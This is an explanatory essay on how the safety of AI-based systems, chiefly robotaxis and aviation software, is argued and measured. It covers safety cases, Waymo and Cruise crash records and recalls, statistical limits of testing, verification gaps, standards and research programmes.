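A developer that wants to remove the driver from its cars may have test miles, simulation results, audits and perhaps a few proofs about its braking software. None of these is enough alone, so somebody has to decide whether the combined evidence is sufficient. Companies increasingly explain that decision in a safety case, which divides the claim that the car is safe into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. A safety case also needs arguments that connect the evidence to the claims, as Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*.

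### One claim about a school bus

American drivers must generally stop when a school bus flashes its red lights, because children may be about to cross. A robotaxi company might claim that its car will not pass such a bus. The table outlines a hypothetical case for that claim.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The car recognises the bus and its signals | Results on labelled images that engineers kept out of training | A lorry may hide the lights |
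| Once it has stopped, the car waits until the signals end | Simulated encounters with buses | Another part of the software may have a reason to move |
| Remote staff will not send the car past the bus | Training records and written procedures | Staff may misread a camera image |
| A software update will not undo any of this | Engineers rerun the tests before each release | The tests cover only the encounters that engineers thought of |

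The argument is that the car can pass the bus only if it misses the signals, moves off too early or follows bad advice. An assessor can challenge that argument as well as the evidence. For example, the car might already be alongside the bus when the lights come on and be unable to stop in time. The main claim could then be false even if all four sub-claims were true.

The claim also needs a maximum failure rate, since no car will be perfect. If the company means fewer than one illegal pass in 10,000 encounters, then by the rule of three it needs 30,000 realistic encounters without an illegal pass.

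### UL 4600 and Waymo's method

The best-known standard for such arguments is UL 4600, which the American standards organisation UL published in 2020. Koopman led the drafting. The standard sets no pass mark for road tests. Developers choose and justify their own safety targets, and the standard gives them long lists of hazards and common mistakes to address. An independent assessor then checks the argument.

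UL 4600 also calls for developers to keep checking their claims after launch, using safety performance indicators. For the school bus, the indicator could be the number of illegal passes per 10,000 encounters. If it rises above the limit, part of the safety case is wrong, even if nobody has been hurt, and the company has to find out which part.

Waymo first published its method in 2020. According to the company, engineers check each new software version against acceptance criteria for the vehicle's design, its driving and the company's operations, using hazard analysis, staged tests and simulations based on recorded driving. The aim is to establish an "absence of unreasonable risk", and Waymo uses a safety case to examine whether the process is good enough to do that. Waymo publishes the method but not all the evidence behind each release, so outsiders cannot reproduce the decision to release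 the software.

One of Waymo's tests compares its software with a model of a human driver who is sober and looking at the danger. This is a stricter standard than the average driver, but the test mostly measures how well the car reacts. In January 2026 a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, California. Waymo said that the child ran out from behind a parked vehicle, that the car braked from about 17 miles per hour to under 6, and that its model driver would have hit the child at about 14. But a careful person might have been driving more slowly past parked cars outside a school. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that two federal agencies are investigating the crash.

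### Confirmation bias and confidence

The computer scientist Nancy Leveson has argued that safety cases invite confirmation bias, because people whose job is to show that a system is safe look for evidence that it is. The standard example is a British military aircraft, a Nimrod, that had a safety case but caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people aboard. In his 2009 review, the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people responsible for the safety case had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and had missed serious dangers in its design.

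Supporters of safety cases reply that engineers should record the reasons an argument might be wrong, then either answer them or openly accept the remaining risk. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, two researchers on software assurance, call these reasons "defeaters". The right-hand column of the table lists a few. An independent assessor can add more, but usually depends on the company for information. Confirmation bias also affects decisions that nobody writes down, which are harder for an outsider to challenge.

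It is also hard to say how much confidence a finished case deserves. Suppose the main claim depends on ten sub-claims and the engineers are 95% sure of each. If the doubts are independent, the chance that all ten are true is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60%.

Confidence in the overall argument could range from 50% to 95%, depending on how the doubts are related. Nobody has a reliable way to choose a figure within that range. In 2017 Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA reviewed the published methods for calculating confidence in such arguments and showed that these methods could give implausible results.

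UL 4600 largely avoids the problem by asking for a convincing argument and continued monitoring rather than an overall probability. That is sensible, but monitoring finds a false claim only after the cars are on public roads. Lee and colleagues, writing about AI in general, note that a traditional safety case stays largely settled until the next design change. A robotaxi's software may change every few weeks, which makes its safety case harder to keep current.

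### The Cruise crash

In late September 2023, Cruise was publicising a study in which its cars had 65% fewer crashes than human ride-hailing drivers in San Francisco. On 2 October, a human driver there hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked but still hit her. It stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over.

Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to investigate the technical causes. Exponent found that the car had wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, after which its software was designed to pull over. The car had also lost track of the woman. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have known they had hit something and would not have driven on without checking.

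The law firm Quinn Emanuel reviewed Cruise's dealings with the authorities and found that staff had shown officials a video of the crash, or tried to over a poor internet connection, but had not said that the car dragged the pedestrian. The firm blamed poor leadership, bad judgement and an "us versus them" attitude, and did not find that Cruise had set out to deceive regulators. In November 2024 Cruise admitted submitting a false report to federal investigators and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

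Cruise recalled 950 cars and estimated that, without the fix, a similar crash could recur once in 10 million to 100 million miles. Its driverless cars had covered only about five million miles, so its crash record would probably not have revealed the fault. A hazard analysis could have revealed it, because it is plausible that someone may be under the car after a crash, and the safe response is for the car to stay still.

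### 82% fewer injury crashes

Waymo has far more driving behind it. Its cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a driver by the end of June 2026. To compare them with people, its researchers estimate how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places:

1. They take police-reported crashes and total miles driven in the counties where Waymo operates.
2. They keep only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road in the comparison, which leaves out freeways.
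3. They count crashed vehicles instead of crashes. If two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, that is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had one in 100. Waymo's figures count its own cars, so the human figures must count cars too.
4. They give more weight to the neighbourhoods where Waymo drives most.
5. They raise the human injury figures because people do not report about 32% of injury crashes to the police.

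The table gives the results. The first three rows follow from the percentages and differences that Waymo publishes.

| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| Airbag opens in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Injury when one vehicle runs into the back of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |

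Three serious crashes is a small number, but chance alone is very unlikely to explain the gap between 3 and 58. Waymo has improved least on rear-end crashes, which now make up nearly half of its injury crashes. The comparison ignores fault, so the rear-end row includes crashes in which another driver hit a Waymo car.

Waymo's researchers published two earlier versions of this analysis in the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*, one in 2024 covering 7.1 million miles and one in 2025 covering 56.7 million. The 2025 version found 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries and 96% fewer injury crashes at junctions, according to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*. Outside specialists checked the method in peer review, but the researchers worked for the company they were assessing. Waymo publishes its crash list and mileage so that others can repeat the calculation.

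IIHS, the insurers' research body, did its own analysis, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), which covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. The researchers kept only the reported crashes serious enough that a person would probably have told the police. By that measure, Waymo had 68% fewer crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes. This is the best evidence that Waymo's headline figure is about right, although IIHS also had to rely on Waymo's mileage and crash reports.

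The results differ between cities. IIHS found 76% fewer police-reportable crashes in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco, and 4% more in Austin, where there were few crashes to count. Waymo's own figure for San Francisco is a 90% reduction, but it covers only injuries. Waymo's weighting also tends to raise the human rate, because it gives more weight to dense neighbourhoods, which have more crashes. San Francisco strongly affects the overall result because it has 30% of Waymo's miles but more than half of the injury crashes expected of human drivers.

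The correction for unreported crashes is also disputed, because the 32% is a national estimate and the true share may vary by city. Without any correction, the human rate falls from 3.77 to about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's rate of 0.67 is still 74% lower. The corrected human benchmark would have to be more than five times too high for Waymo to have no advantage.

A harder objection is that average drivers are a low standard, because the average includes drunk drivers and people in old cars. The age of the cars explains little of Waymo's advantage. In a study by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re that covered 25 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than human-driven vehicles in general and 90% fewer than recent models. Nobody can make the same comparison with sober drivers, because there are no good records of how many miles sober people drive. The average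 is the right benchmark for whether robotaxis have made streets safer, but a passenger choosing between a robotaxi and a good taxi driver would want a comparison with good drivers.

Many Waymo cars also travel empty, which leaves fewer people to injure. But airbags can open whether or not anyone is aboard, and crashes in which airbags opened fell by as much as injuries did.

### What the miles show about deaths

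Waymo's 271.3 million miles are just short of the 275 million that Kalra and Paddock calculated a fleet would have to drive without a death to demonstrate its safety. According to NHTSA, the fleet was already driving about two million miles a week in October 2025, so it must have passed 275 million miles in July 2026.

But two people died in crashes involving Waymo cars during those miles. In January 2025 a speeding driver hit a line of vehicles waiting at a traffic light in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo car, and a person in another vehicle died. That September a motorcyclist in Tempe ran into the back of a Waymo car, and a second driver then hit and killed him. Neither crash suggests that Waymo's software drove badly, but human death rates include crashes like these, so a fair comparison has to count them. With two deaths, RAND's calculation requires about 580 million miles.

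At the national rate for human drivers, about three people would have died over the distance Waymo has driven. Two deaths, or a few more, are too few to show whether Waymo is better or worse. The national rate is also a poor benchmark because it includes freeways and country roads. Waymo says it has not yet driven enough miles to test deaths statistically, so it groups them with serious injuries.

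Indirect evidence suggests that driverless cars should reduce deaths. Waymo's researchers reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated them with the company's software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. The first result is unsurprising, since the software doesn't speed or drive drunk. The second is more impressive, but it depends on how realistic the simulations were.

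Even 580 million miles would show only that the cars had been no worse than human drivers on average. Those miles would be spread across many software versions, and they would not show how the cars behave on freeways or in snow.

### Tesla and the missing miles

Federal rules require robotaxi companies to report crashes but not miles driven. Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily, and IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo. California's new rules call for broader data reporting, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, but they do not cover Tesla's cars in Texas.

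By autumn 2025 Tesla had reported seven crashes involving its robotaxis in Austin and said the cars had driven more than a quarter of a million miles. That is about one crash every 36,000 miles, with an employee aboard who could intervene. With so few crashes, the true crash rate could easily be anywhere from one every 17,000 miles to one every 90,000.

Those numbers don't show whether Tesla's cars are safer than human drivers. Many reported robotaxi crashes are trivial. IIHS examined crashes from companies other than Tesla and judged that only 22% would normally have been reported to the police. Tesla also had the descriptions of its early crashes withheld as confidential, so outsiders could not tell which were serious. If Tesla has a good record, it could easily show this by publishing what Waymo publishes.

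### Failures that release checks missed

Waymo's cars already had software to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles when, in August 2025, Waymo released an update that changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed, explains that the update interacted badly with the older software. A car would stop for a school bus, then drive on while the bus's lights were still flashing because its software classified it as blocking the bus. In Austin, one car passed a bus while a student was still in the road, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses*.

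Waymo traced the fault in October, tested a fix and had it installed in every car by 17 November. The company believed its cars were now better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). But Austin's school district reported five more incidents that month after the update. By January the district had recorded 23 in all, and Education Week (2026) reports that it was still asking Waymo to keep its cars off the road while school buses were running.

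In November 2026 NHTSA began investigating whether the fix was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after the fix. Waymo replied that it has had no school-bus citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). Later updates may have worked, but Waymo's November 2025 tests clearly missed a problem.

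Flooding exposed a different weakness. On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car came to deep water on a road with a 40-mile-per-hour limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected the water, slowed down and kept going. The software responded wrongly to a hazard it had detected, so better sensing would not have helped. Waymo immediately stopped its cars from driving at times and places where fast roads were likely to flood, and recalled 3,791 vehicles. It was still working on a permanent fix in May.

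The freeway failures were the most persistent. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six occasions in April when cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into planned roadworks. Waymo restricted freeway driving, improved its information about closures and then resumed it. But on 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Some failed to recognise the roadworks or gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards.

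That led to the first freeway pause of 2026. Waymo changed the software to recognise roadworks better, give them higher priority and slow down when uncertain. It began returning to freeways on 25 June. The November incidents near San Francisco happened nineteen weeks later and led to California's freeway ban and the second pause. Potter reports that the state's order cited repeated entries into roadworks that earlier fixes had not prevented. Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents".

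Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November, covering all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). One recall concerned closed freeway lanes and had no remedy yet. The other followed a collision at a junction where an officer was directing traffic. The car had obeyed the officer until something briefly hid the officer from view. Waymo had finished updating the software for that problem on 6 November. The fault resembles the one with school buses, since in both cases the car stopped correctly and then set off too soon.

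These incidents are consistent with the 82% reduction. Waymo reported no collisions from the school-bus fault that led to a recall or from the freeway closures, so neither added to its injury count, and the comparison excludes freeways anyway. A fault can also cause injuries without changing the average much. If one caused an extra injury crash every 10 million miles, it would have added about 27 crashes over Waymo's whole record, and the reduction would still have been 79%.

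School buses, floods and roadworks were also foreseeable hazards, and Waymo had written software for at least some of them. Its checks failed to show how the features would work together or whether a repair that passed its tests would work on the road. The crash record is a good reason to let the cars continue on city streets, where they have very probably prevented hundreds of injuries, but a much weaker reason to trust Waymo's claim that it has fixed a specific fault.

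So far, Waymo's most dependable remedy for a fault has been to stop driving where the fault matters, as it did with flood-prone roads and freeways. California wants evidence that the cars can reliably handle roadworks and emergency vehicles before they return to freeways. If "reliably" means entering fewer than one closure in 1,000, Waymo's cars would need to encounter about 3,000 closures under realistic conditions without entering any. Waymo is still testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel, so it can collect that evidence without carrying passengers.

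## Are the missing methods undiscovered, or known and not yet scaled up?

When engineers call the methods for checking AI-based safety systems insufficient, they may mean any of three things.

Some people who say methods are missing mean that nobody has discovered one that would work. For example, nobody knows how to show that a catalogue of road situations is complete, and a catalogue ten times as long would leave the same doubt. Others mean that a method works on small problems but takes too much computation on real ones. The best verification tools settle every collision-avoidance task within minutes, yet they fail on many small vision transformers. Still others mean that people don't use the methods they have. IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo because other companies had not published their mileage, although publishing it requires no research.

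Finding an undiscovered method takes research, which may fail. Scaling up a known method may take only faster computers or a bigger fleet, and getting an unused one adopted takes a regulator, customer or insurer who insists on it. One way to tell these cases apart is to ask whether a budget a thousand times larger would solve the problem.

### Ten research gaps

The National Academies conclude that putting machine learning into physical systems safely requires a new engineering discipline. Machine-learning researchers mostly study a component by itself and try to raise its average score. Safety engineers start from the hazards of the whole machine and want to trace each part's behaviour to a requirement. The National Academies therefore want graduate courses that teach both approaches. This part of their diagnosis largely concerns methods that one field already has and the other doesn't use.

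They also list ten research gaps, which are more mixed. Measuring uncertainty is a good example of a gap where the method is undiscovered, although conformal prediction already works for a network that chooses one label for an image. Engineers hold back some labelled images, record the score that the network gives the correct label in each, and find the cut-off that the correct label scores above in 99% of them. For a new image, the software reports every label that scores above the cut-off. A clear photograph of a fox squirrel may get one label, and a blurred one may get several. The correct label is among the reported labels 99% of the time, provided that the new images resemble the old ones.

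But a robotaxi has to predict the paths of all the cars, cyclists and skateboarders around it. The National Academies found no general way to represent uncertainty about such complicated predictions, or to adjust the stated uncertainty to match how often the predictions are wrong.

Closing other gaps would take labour, experiments and money. Tools for explaining a network's output can reveal that it relied on snow to recognise a bear, but using them takes a lot of human labour. Known ways to make a model learn causes instead of coincidences often require controlled experiments, which may be difficult to run in safety-critical settings. Few public data sets exist for such settings, and providing more mostly takes money and a willingness to share. The National Academies want each data set's task divided into scenarios, each labelled with how much harm a failure could do. Researchers could then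 compete to reduce risk instead of average error.

The National Academies ask for existing methods of mathematical proof to scale up and for new ones "beyond scaling". Citing the 2023 competition, they judged verification to be "orders of magnitude behind" the best vision networks. By 2026 the winning tool could prove narrow requirements for a network with 138 million adjustable numbers, so scaling has made real progress. But the case for new approaches is as strong as before, because a proof about tiny changes to pixels doesn't cover a change in the weather.

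### 97% and one in a billion

The National Academies compare a leading image classifier's 97.0% accuracy with the 99.9999999% that they call a common baseline for safety-critical systems, an error rate of 10⁻⁹. They conclude that existing machine-learning methods alone cannot close this gap.

The comparison mixes units. The 97% is a score per image on ImageNet, which has a thousand categories, including more than a hundred dog breeds, so harmless errors such as mistaking one terrier for another lower the score. Aviation's 10⁻⁹ is a rate per flight hour that includes only catastrophes.

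The 97% figure also overstates the network's accuracy. The National Academies took it from a 2019 paper on a network called EfficientNet, and it matches the share of images whose correct label was among the network's five best guesses. The network's single best guess was right only about 84% of the time.

Converting both figures to the same unit could make the gap much wider. If every misread image caused a catastrophe, a network that processes 108,000 images an hour could misread only about one in 10¹⁴. But most misread images do no harm, because the network reads the next one correctly, the object is far away, or another sensor detects the object.

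A fair comparison would estimate dangerous failures per hour as

n × e × d × m,

where n is the number of encounters per hour that call for a correct detection, e is the chance that the network gets one wrong for long enough to matter, d is the share of those mistakes that would cause harm if nothing else intervened, and m is the share that every other safeguard also misses. Suppose a car has 100 such encounters with pedestrians an hour, the network fails in one in 10,000, one failure in 100 would lead to a collision, and the other safeguards miss one of those in 100. The result is

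100 × 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻² × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁶ per hour.

These values are invented, and each would need its own evidence. ImageNet accuracy is not evidence for any of them. In particular, e has to be measured over encounters, not images, because a network is dangerous when it keeps missing the same person in successive images.

The National Academies' practical conclusion holds even though the comparison is faulty. In this example, the network alone fails once every 100 hours, and luck and the other safeguards provide the rest of the safety. The National Academies recommend designing systems to handle such failures, with extra sensors, fault detection and networks that flag uncertain outputs.

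### What a million test images can establish

Statisticians have long had a way to calculate how far a test score may be from the truth. Hoeffding's inequality, which Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963, applies to any network tested on n independent images. The chance that the measured error rate differs from the true one by t or more is at most

2e^(−2nt²).

Setting this to 5% gives the margin that holds with 95% confidence:

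t = √(ln 40 ÷ 2n).

For a million images, t is about 0.0014, or 0.14 percentage points. A network that scores 97% therefore has a true accuracy between about 96.86% and 97.14%, which is good enough for most purposes.

The margin shrinks only with the square root of the number of images, so a margin ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many. A margin of one in a million needs

n = ln 40 ÷ (2 × 10⁻¹²) ≈ 1.8 trillion images.

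A camera recording 30 images a second would take about 1,950 years to produce them. Collecting that many independent tests would take even longer, because neighbouring images in a video are nearly identical.

This figure somewhat exaggerates the difficulty, because Hoeffding's inequality doesn't account for the fact that errors may be rare. If a network makes no mistakes on three million independent images, the rule of three supports an error rate below one in a million. Hoeffding's method requires the larger number to measure an error rate of any size to within one in a million. For a network known to be wrong about 3% of the time, a sharper calculation gives about 110 billion images, which is still far too many to test.

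The margin is also valid only if engineers chose the network before the test. If they try k networks on the same images and keep the best, they have to replace ln 40 with ln(40k). For a thousand networks, the margin grows only from 0.14 to 0.23 percentage points.

A bound that works on the training images would be even better, because engineers could then train on every rare photograph they have, instead of holding some back, and still know how well the network generalises. But training in effect chooses from all the networks it could have produced, and a network with a million adjustable numbers, each stored in 32 bits, has 2^(32,000,000) possible versions. With a million training images, the formula gives a margin of about 330 percentage points, which is useless because an error rate can't exceed 100%.

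Researchers have found better bounds on error rates by using more information about how training works. In 2017 Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy obtained upper bounds of roughly 16% to 22% for small networks that sorted handwritten digits into two groups. The networks' actual error rate was about 3%. These bounds were an advance on bounds above 100%, but they were still far too high for an aircraft regulator to use.

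All these bounds assume that the images a system processes in use come from the same source as the test images. The National Academies write that the standard theory breaks down when the source changes, "as it inevitably does in real applications". Suppose 1% of the scenes in a new city are of a kind that the test didn't include, and the network gets all of them wrong. Its error rate rises by about one percentage point, seven times the margin that testing on a million images seemed to guarantee.

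### ISO/IEC's three classes

ISO/IEC's technical report sorts AI by whether anyone knows how to make it safe enough, which is close to the distinction between undiscovered and unused methods. It defines three classes:

| Class | Do existing functional safety standards cover it? | Can other methods fill the gap? |
|---|---|---|
| I | Yes, for both development and review | Not needed |
| II | Not fully | Yes, developers can identify additional requirements, methods and techniques |
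| III | No | No, "it is also not possible to satisfy the set of identified properties" |

One component can contain parts from different classes. The ordinary program code that runs a neural network can be Class I, because engineers can review it like any other software. ISO/IEC say deep-learning models are "more likely" to be Class II or Class III. This leaves open whether the missing methods are undiscovered or known, since a Class II model has a route to approval and a Class III model has none.

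The class also depends on current knowledge and on how the model is used. A model could move from Class III to Class II without changing if somebody invented a suitable test. ISO/IEC add that the extra methods work better in some applications than in others.

For Class III, they know of no adequate set of methods at any usage level from A1 to C, even for AI that engineers use only as a tool while developing a safety system. The exception is level D, which covers AI kept separate from the safety function, such as the hydrogen forecasts on a ship.

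*Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Egawa and Mariani, 2022), a set of slides about a draft of the technical report, describes what engineers can build around a model. If a conventional backup exists, the system can detect danger and switch to it. If engineers can define safe limits, a supervisor can keep the model within them. If they have neither, they need several models that vote. Egawa and Mariani recommend making those models as different as possible, with separate teams, labelling rules, training data and sensors. The hardest cases therefore depend on voting, which can fail because the models may all make the same mistake.

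Egawa and Mariani expected the technical report in summer 2023, but it came out in January 2024. It describes problems and possible solutions but sets no requirements. Its successor, the technical specification TS 22440, will set them. BSI, the British standards body, says the project exists because current general standards do not fully cover AI in safety-critical systems, which makes it difficult for industries to adopt AI in them.

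TS 22440 is still in preparation. Comments on a committee draft of Part 3, which contains examples of application, closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC. A committee draft normally has to pass another ballot before publication. The specification should help with Class II by setting out which extra evidence an assessor will accept. It can't do the same for Class III unless researchers first find the methods.

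### The case that present methods are enough

Several researchers and companies think that engineers can already make a convincing case that some uses are safe, if they restrict where a system operates, monitor it and release it gradually.

In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023), software safety specialist Heidy Khlaaf argues that people often choose the wrong safety methods for AI. She criticises the use of techniques designed for hardware, which assume that parts break at random. A trained model fails systematically, so she recommends starting from the hazards of the whole system, as the American military standard MIL-STD-882E does. She also wants every AI system to have an operational design domain. Without one, she writes, nobody can assess the risks of a general-purpose model, because it has too many possible uses.

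Robotaxis support part of her argument. Waymo's cars work in mapped areas, and researchers can compare injuries from their crashes with injuries from human drivers' crashes in the same places. But the cars encountered floods, school buses and roadworks inside the area where they were allowed to drive. Limiting where a car can drive shortens the list of hazards, but it doesn't show that the list is complete or that the car can handle everything on it.

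*Taming Silent Failures* (2025) proposes FAME, a verified monitor that watches an AI component in use, and describes this approach as a "clear, defensible, and auditable path" to certifying AI for the most safety-critical applications. The monitor would serve as the independent safety mechanism that ISO 26262 calls for, and engineers would use its logs to improve the model.

Using a monitor is sensible for dangers that it can detect, but a monitor for a car's vision may miss the same pedestrians as the network it checks.

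Gradual release limits how many people undiscovered dangers can hurt. Suppose a fleet of self-driving taxis has driven a million miles without a serious crash. Its true rate could still be as high as three per million miles, so another two million miles risks about six such crashes. If those miles also pass without one, the upper limit falls to one per million, and the company can expand again. This approach is reasonable for taxis, since each crash usually hurts only a few people and the company can stop after the first, but it is poor for flight controls, since the first failure may kill everyone aboard.

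The National Academies accept that the tools regulated industries already use for safety software are "considered adequate for some types of AI/ML". They point to medical imaging, where software advises a doctor who remains responsible for the patient.

Other researchers combine these claims. In *Correctness, confidence, and context*, a July 2026 keynote to software engineers, Shaw (2026) said that the profession has many ways to build confidence in a system but has never systematically compared them. She wants a "field guide" that lists what each technique can check, what it costs, how well it scales and how much confidence it provides. Engineers would also record a value for each important property of a system, along with how credible the value is and where it came from. For example, they might record that a pedestrian detector misses fewer than 1% of people at night, with high confidence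 if the figure came from track tests but low confidence if it came from simulation.

Shaw's field guide would help people choose among existing methods. But she also thinks the statistical basis of machine learning can't support the hard guarantees that safety engineering needs, and a field guide wouldn't change that.

In *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles*, Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2024) doubt that a general proof of safety is a sensible goal. Engineers use a neural network because they can't write down the relationship it has to learn, so a neat formal solution for such a system "appears contradictory". Supporters of guaranteed safe AI would reply that a proof can concern the outcome rather than the learned relationship, but for driving on a street, the difficulty would then be in modelling the world.

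Ullrich and colleagues find that current methods can't meet the challenges of AI, yet their remedy mostly extends current practice. They recommend that developers state the assumptions built into their data, test them first in simulation and then on real roads, and keep monitoring them in service. When an assumption fails, developers should improve the system or narrow its use. Waymo narrowed its system's use when it stopped driving on freeways.

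### Three programmes that looked for the methods

Governments have paid for several attempts to find better methods. In 2017 DARPA, the American military's research agency, announced the Assured Autonomy programme. DARPA (2020) said the programme was needed because machine learning lacked "the necessary mathematical framework to provide guarantees on correctness". That explanation fits the view that the missing methods are undiscovered.

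Older standards assumed that a person was involved and that a system stopped learning once it was in use. DARPA's *Assured Autonomy* therefore set the goal of "continual assurance", meaning evidence of safety that engineers gather during design and update during operation. According to the Assured Autonomy Tools Portal, one team from Collins Aerospace, Stanford University, the Kestrel Institute and the University of Minnesota planned to combine proofs about networks with runtime monitors and safety cases that a computer could check.

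*Assured Autonomy (Briefing Charts)* lists the programme's results: an assurance architecture, a set of software tools, workshops, a research community and a competition for verifying neural networks. The programme also led to Collins's demonstration of a guard that kept a taxiing aircraft safe despite a defective network. The National Academies credit the programme with a "pivotal role" in advancing verification, but still list verification as a gap. DARPA's funding produced better tools and working demonstrations, but not a general way to certify a learned system.

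Germany's KI Absicherung ("safeguarding AI") project had a narrower target. From 2019 to 2022, a group of carmakers, suppliers and research institutes led by Volkswagen tried to build a convincing safety argument for a neural network that performs one task, detecting pedestrians. They also wanted the industry to agree on how to test such networks.

The project produced computer-generated street scenes, ways to measure and reduce particular weaknesses, and an example of how to connect those measurements to a safety argument. Many of the methods appeared in a free book in 2022. The project did not lead to an agreed pass mark for pedestrian detectors, and in 2024 ISO/PAS 8800 still lacked a specific method for linking a network's requirements to the car's.

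EASA's Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP) project ran from 2022 to 2024. Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis examined how to judge whether data are complete and representative, how well a model generalises, and how stable its answers are. They tried methods on aviation examples, including collision avoidance, speech recognition for air traffic control and the inspection of aircraft for damage.

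MLEAP's final report gave EASA a survey of usable methods and their limits. The survey is useful for writing guidance, but the draft aviation standard still goes no higher than level C.

The three programmes made more progress on methods for finding and reducing faults than on methods for showing that few enough remain. This is some evidence that the second problem needs new ideas, since all three had capable teams and worked on it directly. The evidence isn't conclusive, because each programme lasted only a few years and the largest networks changed greatly in that time.

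### The answer for four uses

A budget a thousand times larger would help some of these systems much more than others. A pilot's altitude adviser and AI-supported breast screening don't need it, because engineers and doctors can already collect enough evidence. The remaining work is to publish the aviation standard and to check screening software on each hospital's own patients.

More money would pay for more cars and better simulators for a city robotaxi. Developers could then measure the injury rate sooner and set a tighter upper bound on the death rate. They still couldn't show before release that they had listed every important hazard. This is true whether the deeper cause of the difficulty is the learned software or the open road.

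Flight control is the hardest case, because no realistic budget would cover three billion hours of test flights. Engineers can prove some properties of a network with a few physical inputs, and they can pair it with a verified backup. But they have no adequate method for verifying a complex network that has to meet the target by itself.

| Use | Failure rate needed | Evidence obtainable | What is missing |
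|---|---|---|---|
| Breast screening, with a radiologist | About the same as without AI: 1.76 interval cancers per 1,000 women | A randomised trial of about 100,000 women | Use: methods exist, but hospitals must apply them locally |
| City robotaxi | No worse than human drivers: about 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles | Before release, simulation and supervised driving; afterwards, injury rates within tens of millions of miles and death rates within hundreds of millions | Scale, for measuring deaths; discovery, for showing that the list of hazards is complete |
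| Pilot's altitude adviser | At most about 10⁻³ failures per flight hour | 3,000 hours without a failure, and comparison with the older algorithm | Use: methods exist, but the standard is unpublished |
| Flight control by a neural network | At most about 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per flight hour | Far less than the 3 billion failure-free hours needed; proofs for simple networks and backups | Discovery: no adequate method for a complex network alone |
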